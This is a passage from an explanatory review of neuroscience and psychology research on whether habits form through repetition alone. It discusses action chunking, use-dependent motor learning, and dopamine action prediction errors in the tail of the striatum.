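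Collins ruled out several simpler explanations for the mistakes, including a fixed preference for particular keys and a tendency to use keys that were correct for many pictures. But the fixed preference was assumed to be the same for every picture. Someone who keeps confusing the cow with a horse, for which key 1 is correct, will repeatedly press key 1 for the cow. These mistakes would share a cause, even if making one did not make the next more likely.

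### How a repetition learner can look like a reward learner

Collins simulated a repetition learner, which treats "wrong" feedback the same as "right", to see what it does alongside working memory. On each of 50 trials, an agent chose between two options, one of which was rewarded more often. When the repetition learner acted alone, it did no better than chance.

The result changed when a simple working memory controlled half of the choice. This memory held only the last result from each option, but that was enough to make the agent choose the better option more often. The repetition learner strengthened those choices and came to favour the better option too. Its preference grew with the difference in how often the two options were rewarded, much as in a learner that tracks rewards.

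This is the arrangement that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed, with working memory in place of a planner. Tasks with only two options can mislead researchers because both kinds of learner get similar experience when a person usually picks the better option. With three keys, people can make two different mistakes, and their choice between those mistakes distinguishes the learners.

Collins tested the account again in a task where a correct answer brought positive feedback only 92 or 77 per cent of the time. The same kind of model fitted the 34 participants best, but the part she calls working memory could now combine the results of several trials. That part used the equation of an ordinary reward learner with forgetting, and it had more influence when there were fewer pictures to learn. The result is evidence against a slow reward learner without limits on memory, but people still learned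 from reward in some form.

Collins also tried a model that combined working memory, a repetition learner and a slow reward learner. It did not fit well enough to justify the extra parameters, but it could reproduce the pattern of mistakes. A slow reward learner may therefore be present but have too little influence to detect in this task. Collins notes that when people are tested long after learning, once working memory can no longer help, their choices fit standard accounts of reward learning. She also acknowledges that an untried reward model might explain the mistakes.

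### Which results show cause and effect?

The strongest causal evidence comes from experiments that controlled how often people took an action. Nebe and colleagues did this through instructions and the choice of which shapes appeared together, and Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel through the number of trials. The two designs have different weaknesses, so they are more convincing together. Relative value could explain the preference for well-practised shapes, but it predicts the wrong choice when A's pair appears more often. More experience of A's rewards could explain that choice, but not the preference among shapes, because all the shapes appeared equally often and people saw the points for both shapes on every trial. Repetition explains both results, though a critic could still explain them without it by using a different account for each.

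The hidden sequence experiment by Wagner and colleagues also provides causal evidence, because the experimenters decided what people repeated. But it does not show whether people learned movements, expectations or rewards. In the grid task, people mostly chose which sequences to repeat, so the evidence comes from how well a model fits the data. Collins controlled the load on memory but not which mistakes people made. Her evidence is stronger than a model comparison alone, because the competing models failed to reproduce a pattern visible in the raw data.

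Three of the five studies come from one group at the Technical University of Dresden, and Wagner and Kiebel co-wrote all three. The group preregistered none of them, and it assumes in all its models that a record of past choices combines with expected reward. Its largest analysis, however, includes six datasets from other laboratories. Nebe and colleagues in Zurich and Collins in Berkeley worked independently of the group and used quite different tasks.

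The experiments show little about how long the effects last. Nebe and colleagues tested people immediately after their final training session, and Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel tested them after a three-minute break. A preference that appears within minutes of practice might be gone a week later, but the driver's habit of turning left has to last at least until the next drive home.

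## Are habits single repeated actions or chunks of several actions?

The driver with the old address walks to the car, drives to the exit, turns left and then makes several more turns, always in the same order. Most models of habit treat each of these actions as a separate choice. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed instead that practice joins actions into a chunk, which a person or animal selects and carries out as one unit.

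### How a chunk can look like a habit

In Dezfouli and Balleine's theory, goal-directed control chooses between single actions and chunks. Once a chunk is chosen, the animal performs its steps in a fixed order, without checking the result of one step before taking the next. They call this arrangement hierarchical because goal-directed control chooses the chunks, which then carry out its decisions. They call a model flat if two controllers compete over every single action.

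*Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2012) tries to explain a result from rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar solution. After training, the sugar came free, but each press delayed it by ten seconds. Rats that had earned 120 deliveries in training learned to hold back, while rats that had earned 360 did not. A value-free habit would persist in this test, but a cached value should fall quickly unless its learning rate is very low, because pressing postpones the reward and waiting brings it.

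Chunks could explain why a rat keeps pressing a lever for food that has been made unpleasant. The rat presses, goes to the food tray, eats, and returns to press again. This cycle contains two possible chunks: "press, then go to the tray", which ends with food, and "go to the tray, then press", which has the food in the middle. Suppose the rat has learned that the second chunk brings a total reward of 1, and the experimenter then makes the food so unpleasant that it is worth −1. A rat that considers each press separately expects −1 and stops, but a rat that uses the chunk still expects a total of 1 because it hasn't run the chunk since the food changed. It goes to the tray and then presses automatically, even though the press has no cached value or habit strength of its own.

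The remembered total is rather like a cached value, so the theory removes stored values from the steps inside a chunk but not necessarily from the chunk as a whole.

The effect of devaluing an outcome therefore depends on where it falls in the chunk. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, explain that goal-directed control responds to changes in what the whole chunk leads to, but not to changes inside it. If the food comes at the end, the rat should stop choosing the chunk once it dislikes the food.

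The theory could still explain the driver's mistake, even though the old flat comes at the end of the drive. It allows for slips, in which the start of one activity sets off a familiar chunk. Dezfouli and colleagues give the example of someone who means to take off only their shoes but takes off their socks as well. The drive to the new flat begins with the same steps as the drive to the old one, so those steps could set off the old chunk.

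### When is a chunk worth forming?

A chunk saves time, but the animal gives up the chance to adapt its second step to the result of the first. In the 2012 theory, an animal should join action a to action b when

Σₛ P(s)[V(s) − Q(s,b)] < Rτ

Here P(s) is the probability that a leads to situation s, V(s) is the value of the best action there, and Q(s,b) is the value of doing b there, whether or not it is the best action. The left side is the expected loss from not checking. On the right, R is the average reward per second and τ is the time saved.

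In their simulations, Dezfouli and Balleine assumed that a planned action takes 0.4 seconds and a step within a chunk takes 0.1 seconds, so τ, the time saved, is 0.3 seconds. If a rat earns 0.2 units of reward per second, that time is worth 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 units. Suppose a light follows half of the rat's presses and a tone follows the other half. Going to the tray is best after the light, but another action is better by 0.1 units after the tone. Always going to the tray loses an average of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 units per press, which is less than the 0.06 gained, so the chunk is worth forming. If the other action were better by 0.2 units, the average loss would be 0.1 units, and the rat should check which signal occurred before acting.

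The animal can estimate this loss from the reward prediction errors that follow the second action. Once the chunk forms, the animal stops evaluating its steps, so the estimate no longer changes. Only a fall in average reward can then break up the chunk. This is why the simulated rats eventually stopped pressing when each press delayed their food. When free food made pressing pointless but didn't lower their average reward, the model predicted that they would press indefinitely.

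The rule does not include the number of repetitions, but practice still matters because the animal needs experience to learn that the second step is safe. Dezfouli and Balleine started their simulations with a high estimated cost that fell slowly, so that chunks would form late in training.

To form a chunk, actions also have to follow a predictable order. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that a rat with two levers doesn't always press the same one after visiting the tray, so the visit and the press don't join. This would explain why Kosaki and Dickinson's rats with two levers remained sensitive to devaluation. But Holland's rats also practised two responses, and those that earned the same food from both became insensitive. The theory can explain this only if those rats settled into a fixed order.

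Another prediction is that chunks break up when rewards stop, because saving time is then worth less. Dezfouli and colleagues gave 20 rats long training, with about 450 sugar deliveries each, and made half of them averse to the sugar. They then let the rats press for ten minutes without reward. The two groups pressed about equally in the first five minutes (p = 0.91), but the rats with the aversion pressed less in the last five (p = 0.016).

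The researchers acknowledge that the rats may instead have reacted to the change in conditions when the sugar stopped coming. A repetition model could also produce the same pattern. In the earlier worked example, a well-practised rat skips about one press in six after devaluation, so its habit would weaken faster than the habit of a rat that still wants the food.

### Repeating the second key press

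Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested the theory with a version of the two-step task, which 15 people played for 270 trials each. They pressed a left or right key to reach one of two slot machines, then pressed left or right again to play it. On the first press, each key led to its usual machine 70 per cent of the time. Because both steps used the same two keys, people could learn "left, then right" as a chunk.

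Suppose a player presses left, reaches the blue machine, presses right and wins. On the next trial the player presses left again but reaches the green machine. A player who chooses one step at a time will rely on what they know about the green machine, while a player who is running "left, then right" as a chunk will press right anyway.

When the machine had changed, people who had just won tended to repeat their second key if they had also repeated the first (p < 0.008 for the interaction), but not in general. This counts against the idea that they simply transferred a good opinion of the second key from one machine to the other, because they would then have repeated it whichever first key they pressed.

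Reaction times supported the same conclusion. After a win, when people repeated the first key, they were faster to repeat the second key than to switch. There was no reliable difference after a loss, so the effort of switching is unlikely to explain the result.

Dezfouli and Balleine also compared eight hierarchical models with eight flat models that combined planning and cached values. The best hierarchical model beat the best flat one for 12 of the 15 people. The estimated probability that the hierarchical family was more common in the population than the flat family was 0.99.

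None of the flat models had a habit strength for the second press, so this comparison is weak evidence about value-free habits. The raw choices are more informative. A value-free habit of pressing left and then right should grow after losses as well as wins, but people showed the chunk pattern only after wins. Perhaps 270 trials were too few for a slow habit to develop, but repetition alone doesn't explain the pattern.

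Chunks might also explain why players in the original two-step task tend to repeat their first choice after any win. A player who wins with "left, then right" learns that this chunk leads to a win, whichever machine came in between. Morris and Cushman point out that this explanation works only if all wins look the same to the player. In their version, 96 people earned between −5 and 5 points, and the final screen showed which second-step option had produced the points. A planner could then work out which chunk would usually lead back to a good result. In simulations, planners with chunks no longer generally tended to repeat their first choice after a reward.

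The participants still showed this tendency, and they also repeated and sped up their second presses, as Dezfouli and Balleine had found. Morris and Cushman conclude that people use both chunks and model-free learning. Their argument assumes that people remembered how they had reached each result, not just whether it was good or bad.

### Chunks in animals

Monkeys also continue a learned sequence after it stops being correct. In one experiment that Dezfouli and Balleine describe, monkeys learned to press three buttons as they lit up in a fixed order. When the experimenters changed the position of the third button, the monkeys still pressed the old one on the first trial and sometimes on the second.

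According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, rats in a two-stage task showed the same pattern as humans, but only after long training. At first they repeated whichever press had come just before the reward. Later they repeated the whole rewarded pair of presses, even when a rare transition had taken them to a different second stage.

Recordings from the dorsolateral striatum suggest how the brain might mark the boundaries of a chunk. Smith and Graybiel describe rats learning to run a T-shaped maze. At first, neurons in this region were active throughout the run, but with practice their activity became concentrated at the start and end. When the experimenters removed or greatly reduced the rewards, the activity spread across the run again. When they restored the rewards, the practised pattern soon returned almost in full. This fits the prediction that chunks break up without reward, although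 the quick return suggests the brain had kept them in some form.

However, the region may not be needed to run a chunk. Dezfouli and Balleine cite a study in which inactivating the main output of this part of the striatum didn't slow practised sequences. They suggest the striatum may still help hand over control to the chunk.

### Fluent actions that remain goal-directed

*Hierarchical Action Control* lists four features of a habit. The action is fast, takes much the same form each time, belongs to a chunk, and doesn't respond to changes in its outcome. These features don't always occur together.

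Garr and Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task*, trained rats on a sequence for either 20 or 60 days and then devalued the reward. On an overall measure of performance, both groups were equally goal-directed. This result is compatible with the chunk theory if the reward came after the last step, but it means a fluent sequence isn't necessarily a habit as devaluation tests measure it.

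*Two facets of automaticity* reports that people whose movements had become more automatic, as measured by their speed and consistent timing, responded less habitually after devaluation. The same relationship appeared in a preregistered study. This is surprising if chunking causes both fluency and insensitivity to devaluation, because the two should then usually increase together.

Other rats have become both fluent at a sequence and insensitive to devaluation. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, rats waited for a lever to appear and then pressed it five times for a reward. The researchers had previously found that rats trained this way soon press automatically and respond relatively little to devaluation. But the lever's appearance is also a conspicuous cue. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome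 Devaluation* proposes that such a cue encourages stimulus-response habits, which would explain the insensitivity even if the five presses had not become a chunk.

Researchers can also measure how devaluation affects each step. If a chunk ends in food, devaluing the food should make a rat less willing to start the chunk but shouldn't affect the later steps once the rat has started. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum in the acquisition of skilled action sequencing in rats*, rats had to poke their noses into five holes. In one group, devaluation reduced the first and third pokes but had no reliable effect on the second, fourth and fifth. The drop in the third poke doesn't fit the prediction. However, the rats soon gave up when no food came and completed very few sequences, so this is weak evidence either way.

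### Repeating actions or repeating sequences

A value-free theorist can accept that actions form chunks and disagree only about how the chunks form. In the model of Wagner and colleagues, the strength of a key press depends on the two presses before it, so repetition strengthens a sequence. In the model of the grid task, repetition strengthens whole sets of moves. These hybrid models share some predictions with the chunk theory and others with a model that strengthens single actions.

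| Test | Chunk chosen for its outcome | Repetition of single actions | Repetition of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual situation appears partway through | Usual next step | Whatever the animal has mostly done in that situation | Usual next step |
| The animal starts partway through | Chooses by goals | Responds from habit | Little habit, as the earlier steps are missing |
| Speed | Later steps are fast | Each step is as fast as its own practice allows | Steps are fast after the usual earlier ones |
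| The final outcome loses its value | Stops starting the chunk | May continue | May continue |

Evidence from response speed favours sequences of some kind over single actions. Dezfouli and Balleine cite experiments in which people and animals press a matching button for each cue. They become faster when the cues follow a fixed order than when the order is random, even though they can practise each response equally often in both conditions. Some monkeys press the next button before its cue appears. A habit triggered only by the current cue can't explain this.

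Results are harder to interpret when the whole sequence loses its value. In an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues, rats earned one food by pressing two levers in one order and another food by pressing them in reverse. After one food lost its value, the rats performed its sequence less, although their individual presses seemed insensitive to the change. *Hierarchical Action Control* treats this as evidence against value-free sequences. But both sequences used both levers, so comparing the levers could not show which food the rats had stopped wanting. A value-free theorist could also reply that goal-directed control was still choosing the sequences and that the rats hadn't practised enough for habit to outweigh it.

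Ostlund and colleagues later found that devaluation affected rats less when they pressed the lever and went straight to the tray than when they only pressed. This links chunks to insensitivity to devaluation, but the food comes at the end of that chunk, where the theory predicts that goal-directed control should respond to the change. The theory can explain the result if the chunk continued beyond the visit to the tray.

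An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by varying the value of time. Two groups of rats could perform the same sequence equally often for the same food, with one group waiting less between trials and so earning more food per minute. Under the cost-benefit rule, that group should form the chunk after fewer repetitions, but if repetition alone builds the sequence, both groups should need the same number. Experimenters could also have people repeat a fixed sequence in a task where they would earn clearly more by checking after the first step. A value-free habit should still grow, but no chunk should form under the cost-benefit rule.

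## Does making a movement bias the next one towards it?

When people choose between actions, the one they repeat usually brings them some reward, even if only the satisfaction of following an instruction. Movement experiments can better separate the effects of repetition from those of reward. A person can reach a wide object equally well from slightly different directions, so an experimenter can change which direction they practise without changing how often they succeed. In many such experiments, people's later movements shift towards the ones they have recently repeated, an effect researchers call use-dependent learning.

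### Thumb twitches

In an early study, *Rapid plasticity of human cortical movement representation induced by practice*, Classen, Liepert and colleagues (1998) examined involuntary movements. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse activates neurons through the skull, to make the thumb twitch in a consistent direction. Participants then practised moving the thumb in a different direction, and afterwards the same stimulation moved it towards the practised one. Most people needed 15 or 30 minutes of practice before this happened, and the shift lasted several minutes. The shift was much smaller with electrical stimulation that acted more directly on the fibres leaving the cortex, which suggests that practice had changed the cortex itself.

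A twitch has no goal, so this shift cannot come from a decision to move in the practised direction. Practice may not require movement. In *An acute session of motor imagery training induces use-dependent plasticity* (Ruffino, Gaveau and colleagues, 2019), people only imagined moving the thumb at 90° to the direction of their twitches. The twitches turned towards the imagined direction by 44° on average, compared with −1° in a control group, although people varied widely. The learning may therefore depend on repeated activity in the brain areas that prepare a movement.

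### Reaching for a bar

In *Use-dependent and error-based learning of motor behaviors*, Diedrichsen, White and colleagues (2010) asked participants to reach so as to move a horizontal bar up a screen to a bar-shaped target. Only the upward part of the hand's movement affected the bar, as *Errors and use both contribute to learning* (2010), a blog post about the study, explains. A robot then guided each person's hand along a path tilted by 8°. When people moved by themselves again, they kept reaching in the tilted direction. They were not correcting an error, because the tilt had never made them miss, and it had not made them more successful either.

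In a second experiment, people moved their own hands, but the robot confined the movement to a tilted channel. If the channel tilted left, people learned to push right against its wall, so their first free reaches went to the right. This is error-based learning, in which people adjust a movement to cancel a disturbance. Diedrichsen and colleagues found that this effect was brief and gave way to a longer-lasting shift in the direction of the channel. Since the two effects went in opposite directions, they probably came from different kinds of learning.

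*The Binding of Learning to Action in Motor Adaptation* points out that use-dependent learning is much weaker, or absent, when the direction of a movement matters to the task. In *Action history influences subsequent movement via two distinct processes*, Marinovic, Poh and colleagues (2017) suspect that the bias still forms in these cases but that people correct it when they see themselves miss.

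### A rule for the bias

Wood, Morton and Kim (2021), in *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning*, give a simple update rule:

w ← Ew + Fx

Here w is the bias, x is the movement the person has just made, E is the share of the bias that remains from one movement to the next, and F is the learning rate. The rule does not include reward. Wood and colleagues report that the average learning rate in the study by Diedrichsen and colleagues was 0.038.

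Suppose E is 0.95 and a robot guides the hand at 8° from straight ahead. The first movement creates a bias of 0.038 × 8 ≈ 0.30°, and the second raises it to 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.30 ≈ 0.59°. After 50 movements it is 5.6°, close to its maximum of 6.1°. When the robot lets go, a person who means to reach straight ahead will reach 5.6° to the side. The rule also applies to this movement, so each reach multiplies the bias by 0.95 + 0.038 = 0.988, and the bias takes about 57 reaches to halve. If people did not learn from their own biased reaches, it would halve in about 14.

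If E and F add up to 1, the rule has the same form as the 2019 update for habit strength, except that it uses an angle instead of 1 or 0. The bias would then stay the same until the person moved in a different direction for some other reason.

### Stronger connections or learned expectations?

Verstynen and Sabes found that when people had recently reached for targets near one location, their reaches there became less variable, but their reaches to other targets shifted towards it. The shift was larger when the recent targets had been close together. One explanation is that people learn where targets tend to appear and combine this expectation with what they see. In a Bayesian version of this idea, they aim at

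(σₛ²m + σₚ²t) / (σₚ² + σₛ²)

where m is the average direction of recent targets, σₚ is their spread, t is the direction of the new target and σₛ is the person's uncertainty about what they see. Suppose recent targets were centred on 0°, the new one is at 30° and σₛ is 3°. If the recent targets had a spread of 6°, the person aims at 24°, a bias of 6°. If they had a spread of 12°, the bias is only 1.8°.

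Hebbian learning can have almost the same effect. Verstynen and Sabes (2011), in *An analysis of the emergence of adaptive Bayesian priors from Hebbian learning*, analysed a neural network whose units each respond most strongly to one direction. A reach mainly strengthens the connections between units whose directions are close to its own. When a new target appears, the input pulls the network's activity towards the new direction, the strengthened connections pull it towards the old one, and it settles in between. If recent targets were spread out, the changes to the connections are smaller and more diffuse, so the pull towards the old direction is weaker. With only two fitted parameters, the Bayesian formula closely matched the network's biases, so the effect of spread cannot show whether people calculate with probabilities.

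In the Bayesian account, the person learns where targets appear, which they could do by watching, whereas the strength of a value-free habit depends on what the person does. People can learn where to expect targets. Berniker, Voss and Kording (2010), in *Learning Priors for Bayesian Computations in the Nervous System*, changed the distribution of target locations in an estimation task and found that people learned the new average quickly and the new spread more slowly.

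Wood and colleagues compared the two accounts in 18 people walking on a treadmill. For 500 strides, participants followed targets that made one step longer than the other. The difference averaged 22 per cent of the two steps' combined length (61 cm and 39 cm, for example). The targets were constant in one session, somewhat variable in another and highly variable in a third. The experimenters then removed the targets and asked people to walk normally. The Bayesian model predicted a smaller bias after more variable practice, while the update rule predicted about the same bias in all three sessions.

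People could not immediately walk normally, although they no longer had any reason to step unevenly. Over the first five strides, the bias was smaller after highly variable practice than after constant practice, as the Bayesian model predicted. But this difference soon faded, leaving a small, lasting bias of similar size in every session, which fits the update rule better. Wood and colleagues could explain both results with a model that learns only from recent movements, but they adjusted the model after seeing the data.

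### Time to prepare

Much of the bias may arise because people prepare the movement they expect to need. Marinovic and colleagues had participants push with the wrist to move a cursor towards a target, in time with the last of four tones. Most targets appeared in roughly the same direction. When a target appeared in a different direction 150 milliseconds before the push was due, people pushed partly towards the usual direction, and every extra 10° between the two directions added about 5.6° to the bias. When the target appeared 500 milliseconds before the push was due, the bias was weak or absent.

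In *Dissociable use-dependent processes for volitional goal-directed reaching*, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that this kind of bias also appears when people can start whenever they like. One target appeared on about 87 per cent of trials and six others on about 2 per cent each. In their second experiment, new participants had to wait half a second after seeing the target before they could move.

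| Distance of the rare target from the frequent one | Average bias, free to start (10 people) | Average bias after a half-second wait (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 7.6° | 3.3° |
| 60° | 19.9° | 3.5° |
| 90° | 28.2° | 2.8° |

In the first experiment, many reaches went close to the rare target, others went towards the frequent one, and some went in between, so the large average biases do not describe a typical reach. The reaches that started soonest had the largest biases. Tsay and colleagues reanalysed Verstynen and Sabes's data and found the same pattern, so a large part of that well-known effect probably came from incomplete preparation.

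The remaining bias of about 3° did not shrink when people took longer to start and was about the same at every distance. Tsay and colleagues attribute it to a change in how the brain carries out a movement it has already planned.

Marinovic and colleagues tried to separate repetition from expectation. On each trial, people pushed towards one of three targets and then towards a second target, which stayed in the same place throughout a block. People could not use the second target to predict which of the three would come next. But when it was 45° to one side of the middle target instead of in line with it, their first pushes shifted towards it by 8° to 11°. The shift was about the same whether they had 150 or 500 milliseconds to prepare, so it did not come from guessing the next target. But people did know where the second push would go, and preparing for it might have biased the first push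 in that direction. In a related experiment, the bias tended to grow as people repeated the same pair of pushes, which fits a gradual effect of repetition.

### Is success a hidden reward?

Participants may find hitting a target rewarding. Tsay and colleagues note that earlier human studies of use-dependent learning always included some reinforcement, such as encouragement or points. In their second experiment, 16 people saw the frequent target turn green and heard a pleasant sound when they reached it accurately. The other 16 got no feedback during the main part of the experiment and could not see their hands. The rewarded group became more accurate, but the remaining bias differed between the groups by only 0.1°, with a standard error of 0.9°. This is evidence that the bias does not need reward, though reward could still change it by a degree or more. The bias may also have reached its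 limit in both groups.

Dopamine can affect use-dependent learning in other conditions. Tsay and colleagues cite a finding that levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels, increases the shift in TMS-evoked twitches after practice. This could mean that reward strengthens practised movements, or that dopamine makes neural connections easier to change whether or not the person is rewarded.

Haith and Krakauer (2013), in *Model-Based and Model-Free Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning*, review experiments by Huang and colleagues in which success did matter. Participants moved a cursor that travelled at an angle to their hand, so they had to aim to one side. People who have done this before often learn faster the second time, an effect called savings. In one group, the angle changed unpredictably from trial to trial around an average of 20°. These participants learned to compensate for the average,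 but they rarely succeeded and never repeated a successful movement. When they later faced a constant angle, they learned no faster than beginners. In the other group, the same hand movement succeeded on every trial, and participants later learned substantially faster.

This comparison cannot separate success from repetition, because the second group had more of both. Another experiment showed that people were recalling a movement rather than the angle. Learning to compensate for one angle sped up learning of the opposite angle, as long as the same hand movement solved both.

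Other results suggest that savings and use-dependent biases have different causes. Haith and Krakauer report that repetition can bias movements without producing savings. Practising with targets spread evenly in all directions produces savings but no use-dependent bias. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose many of their dopamine neurons, learn to compensate for an angled cursor as well as other people of their age but show almost no savings. Success therefore seems to help people recall a movement that worked, while repetition alone can bias later movements towards earlier ones.

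### From movements to choices

The bias that remains after a half-second wait is the best evidence here for learning without reward, but it does not change which action people choose. Tsay's participants still reached for the rare target, but were about 3° off. Similarly, a driver who has practised a sharp left turn might turn the wheel slightly too far on a gentler bend, but would still take the intended road.

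The update rules also differ in what they store. A model of movement can describe the bias with a single running average, because a movement can fall between two practised directions. A model of choice needs a separate strength for each action, because a driver choosing between left and right, for example, cannot take a road halfway between them.

The bias in preparation is closer to a choice, because some hurried reaches went towards the wrong target. These errors resemble the habitual responses people make in forced-response tasks when they have little time. But a person who expects the frequent target has good reason to prepare for it, so the errors may not come from a habit of making the movement.

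Most of these biases also build up within a single session, and the researchers measured them at most minutes later. Hammerbeck, Yousif and colleagues (2013), in *Movement speed is biased by prior experience*, found a longer-lasting effect. They trained people for three days to make a 25-centimetre reach within either 300 or 900 milliseconds. On the fourth day, people's reaches shifted towards the speed they had practised, even under other time limits. But training required them to meet a time limit, so success may have helped build this bias.

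## What in the brain could strengthen an action each time it is performed?

For repetition to build a habit, the brain needs records of the situation and the action just taken, and a way to link them that doesn't depend on reward. In the driver's case, some neurons respond to the sight of the car park exit and others to turning left. The connections between them would have to strengthen with every left turn, whether or not the evening went well.

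The strengthening could happen in the striatum, which receives information about the situation from the cortex and belongs to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select actions. The connections from cortex to striatum change with experience, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews evidence that the burst of dopamine after an unexpected reward strengthens some of those that were active just beforehand. For a value-free habit to form this way, either the connections must strengthen without a burst of dopamine, or something other than reward must cause the burst.

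### What lesions leave undecided

Devaluation tests on rats with brain damage suggest that habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum and its dopamine supply. The neighbouring dorsomedial striatum seems to matter more for goal-directed action. Bogacz cites a study in which inactivating this second region made animals worse at learning which action led to a larger reward.

These results help locate habits in the brain, but they don't show how habits form. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum would remove whatever was stored there, whether cached values or habit strengths built by repetition. The effect of losing dopamine is also ambiguous, since dopamine might carry either kind of prediction error or simply allow connections to change.

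As a clue, Bogacz points out that the dopamine neurons best known for signalling reward prediction errors are in the ventral tegmental area, which has no major projections to the dorsolateral striatum. The dorsolateral striatum gets its dopamine from the substantia nigra, where such signals are less common. In one study, mice moved spontaneously and received rewards at random times. The neurons that responded to reward were in the ventral tegmental area, while most of those that responded to movement were in the substantia nigra.

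However, reward signals do reach the dorsolateral striatum, the region that habits depend on. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* models the dopamine released there after an outcome as a form of reward prediction error, the reward minus the reward predicted from the stimulus. The region may therefore not learn from repetition alone.

### Hebbian links and action prediction errors

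The simplest candidate is a Hebbian link, which also offers one explanation of why repeated movements bias later ones:

w ← w + αsa

Here w is the strength of the link, s is 1 when the cue is present and a is 1 when the animal performs the action. Nothing limits the link's growth, so modellers often add some decay. If the link also loses a fraction α of its strength whenever the cue is present, the rule becomes

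w ← w + αs(a − w)

With a single cue, this is the 2019 update for habit strength, so the brain could follow it without neurons that broadcast an action prediction error.

The two mechanisms make different predictions when there are several cues. Suppose the car park exit already predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.9, and someone puts up a new sign beside it. With α = 0.1, the next left turn strengthens the Hebbian link from the sign by 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. An action prediction error is calculated from both cues together, and the exit already predicts most of the turn, so the link from the sign grows by only 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01. If the sign later appeared at a different exit, it would be more likely to trigger a left turn under the Hebbian rule than under the prediction error rule.

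Bogacz proposes a circuit that could calculate the error. In this circuit, dopamine neurons in the habit system receive one signal that reflects the chosen action and an inhibitory signal that reflects the action the habit system predicts. The neurons respond to the difference, and the dopamine they release changes the connections from cortex to striatum.

Each action has its own prediction error, but individual dopamine neurons may not be specific to one action. Bogacz's solution is to broadcast only the error for the chosen action. A rise in dopamine then strengthens the link to that action and weakens the links to the others. If the driver's habit strengths are 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, a left turn produces an error of 0.1 and a right turn an error of 0.9. This is still a kind of Hebbian learning, because the change depends on activity in both the cortex and the striatum, but dopamine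 controls the size of the change.

In this model, dopamine trains the habit but isn't needed to perform it. After 119 training trials, Bogacz's simulated animal could no longer plan an action without any dopamine, but after 359 trials it could still respond. This fits an experiment in which blocking dopamine slowed animals' responses to reward cues early in training but not after long practice.

The model predicts that dopamine in the habit system should be high early in training, fall as the action becomes habitual, and rise again after a reversal. In Bogacz's simulation, the old habit kept growing for about 20 trials after the rewards changed, because the simulated animal was still choosing the old action. A large action prediction error occurs only when the animal starts to act against its habit, whereas a reward prediction error should appear as soon as the old action fails to bring its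 usual reward.

### A movement signal in the tail of the striatum

Greenstreet and colleagues looked for an action prediction error in the tail of the striatum, the part furthest back. Mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, which signaled whether water was available on the left or the right. The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the tail and, for comparison, in the ventral striatum, where reward prediction errors are well established.

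Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when mice turned away from the recorded side of the brain. It responded little to the sound or the water.

| Change | Tail, as the mouse moves | Ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Mice learn the task | Falls | Response to the sound grows |
| The mouse made the same choice the last time it heard the sound | Smaller | Response to the sound is larger |
| White noise replaces a familiar sound | Rises | Response to the sound falls |
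| The reward is three times larger than usual, or missing | No significant change | Rises or falls with the reward |

An action prediction error should produce this pattern. White noise is especially informative because the mice made a familiar movement in response to an unfamiliar sound. The noise caused no significant response when mice heard it while exploring an open arena.

Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, raises another possible explanation for the fall in the dopamine signal during learning. Mice get faster with practice, so the fall might reflect changes in how they move. Greenstreet and colleagues found that the signal still fell with practice after they allowed for speed and turning angle. Collingwood, whose thesis Bogacz supervised, refitted the recordings and found that action prediction errors described them better than reward prediction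 errors did.

To test whether the signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release extra dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain while mice heard the sound for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose the opposite side. The light did not make them more likely to do so on the same trial, so it seems to have affected learning rather than triggered the movement. Releasing dopamine there when mice reached a side port had no effect, and mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation. Both results make it less likely that the extra dopamine acted as a reward.

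Natural variation in the dopamine signal showed a similar pattern. After a larger dopamine response, mice were more likely to repeat their choice on the next trial, and they followed a more similar path. These analyses were correlational and used only four and six mice, so the stimulation experiment is stronger evidence.

### Two controllers in one simulation

Greenstreet and colleagues then simulated a value-free controller alongside an actor-critic learner. For each sound, the simulation adds the two controllers' preferences and some random noise, and chooses the action with the highest total. The links change as follows:

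value-based link ← value-based link + 0.04 × reward prediction error

value-free link ← value-free link + 0.02 × action prediction error

Only the links between the current sound and the chosen action receive these updates. The value-free controller cannot learn the task alone, because nothing steers it towards the correct action. The value-based controller can, but the two learn faster together. Once the simulated mouse has learned from reward to go the correct way 80 per cent of the time, the value-free link to the correct action receives four times as many updates as the link to the incorrect one.

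Some of this benefit may not depend on repetition. The random noise stays the same size, so any second set of links that favours the correct action will make mistakes less common. A faster value-based controller might bring a similar improvement.

The simulation also shows how control could pass from one system to the other without an arbiter. As rewards become predictable, reward prediction errors shrink and the actor's links drift back to their starting values. The value-free links remain and take over. This handover requires the actor to forget, an assumption that Greenstreet and colleagues base on other studies of the striatum.

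Experiments on the mice support the timing. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training. The effect began to grow consistently once mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65 per cent of trials. Mice with damage to the tail of the striatum fell behind healthy ones at a similar stage. In expert mice, a drug that silenced this region impaired performance, but the same drug in the dorsomedial striatum did not.

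Infusing a drug that blocks a common form of plasticity into the tail during training slowed learning, but the drug did not affect expert mice. The tail therefore seems to store something that the mice learn and later rely on. But silencing the tail would have little effect before it had stored much, however it learns, so a slow system trained by reward could produce the same timing. The evidence for a value-free rule comes mainly from the dopamine recordings and the stimulation.

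### Is it a prediction error, and does it build habits?

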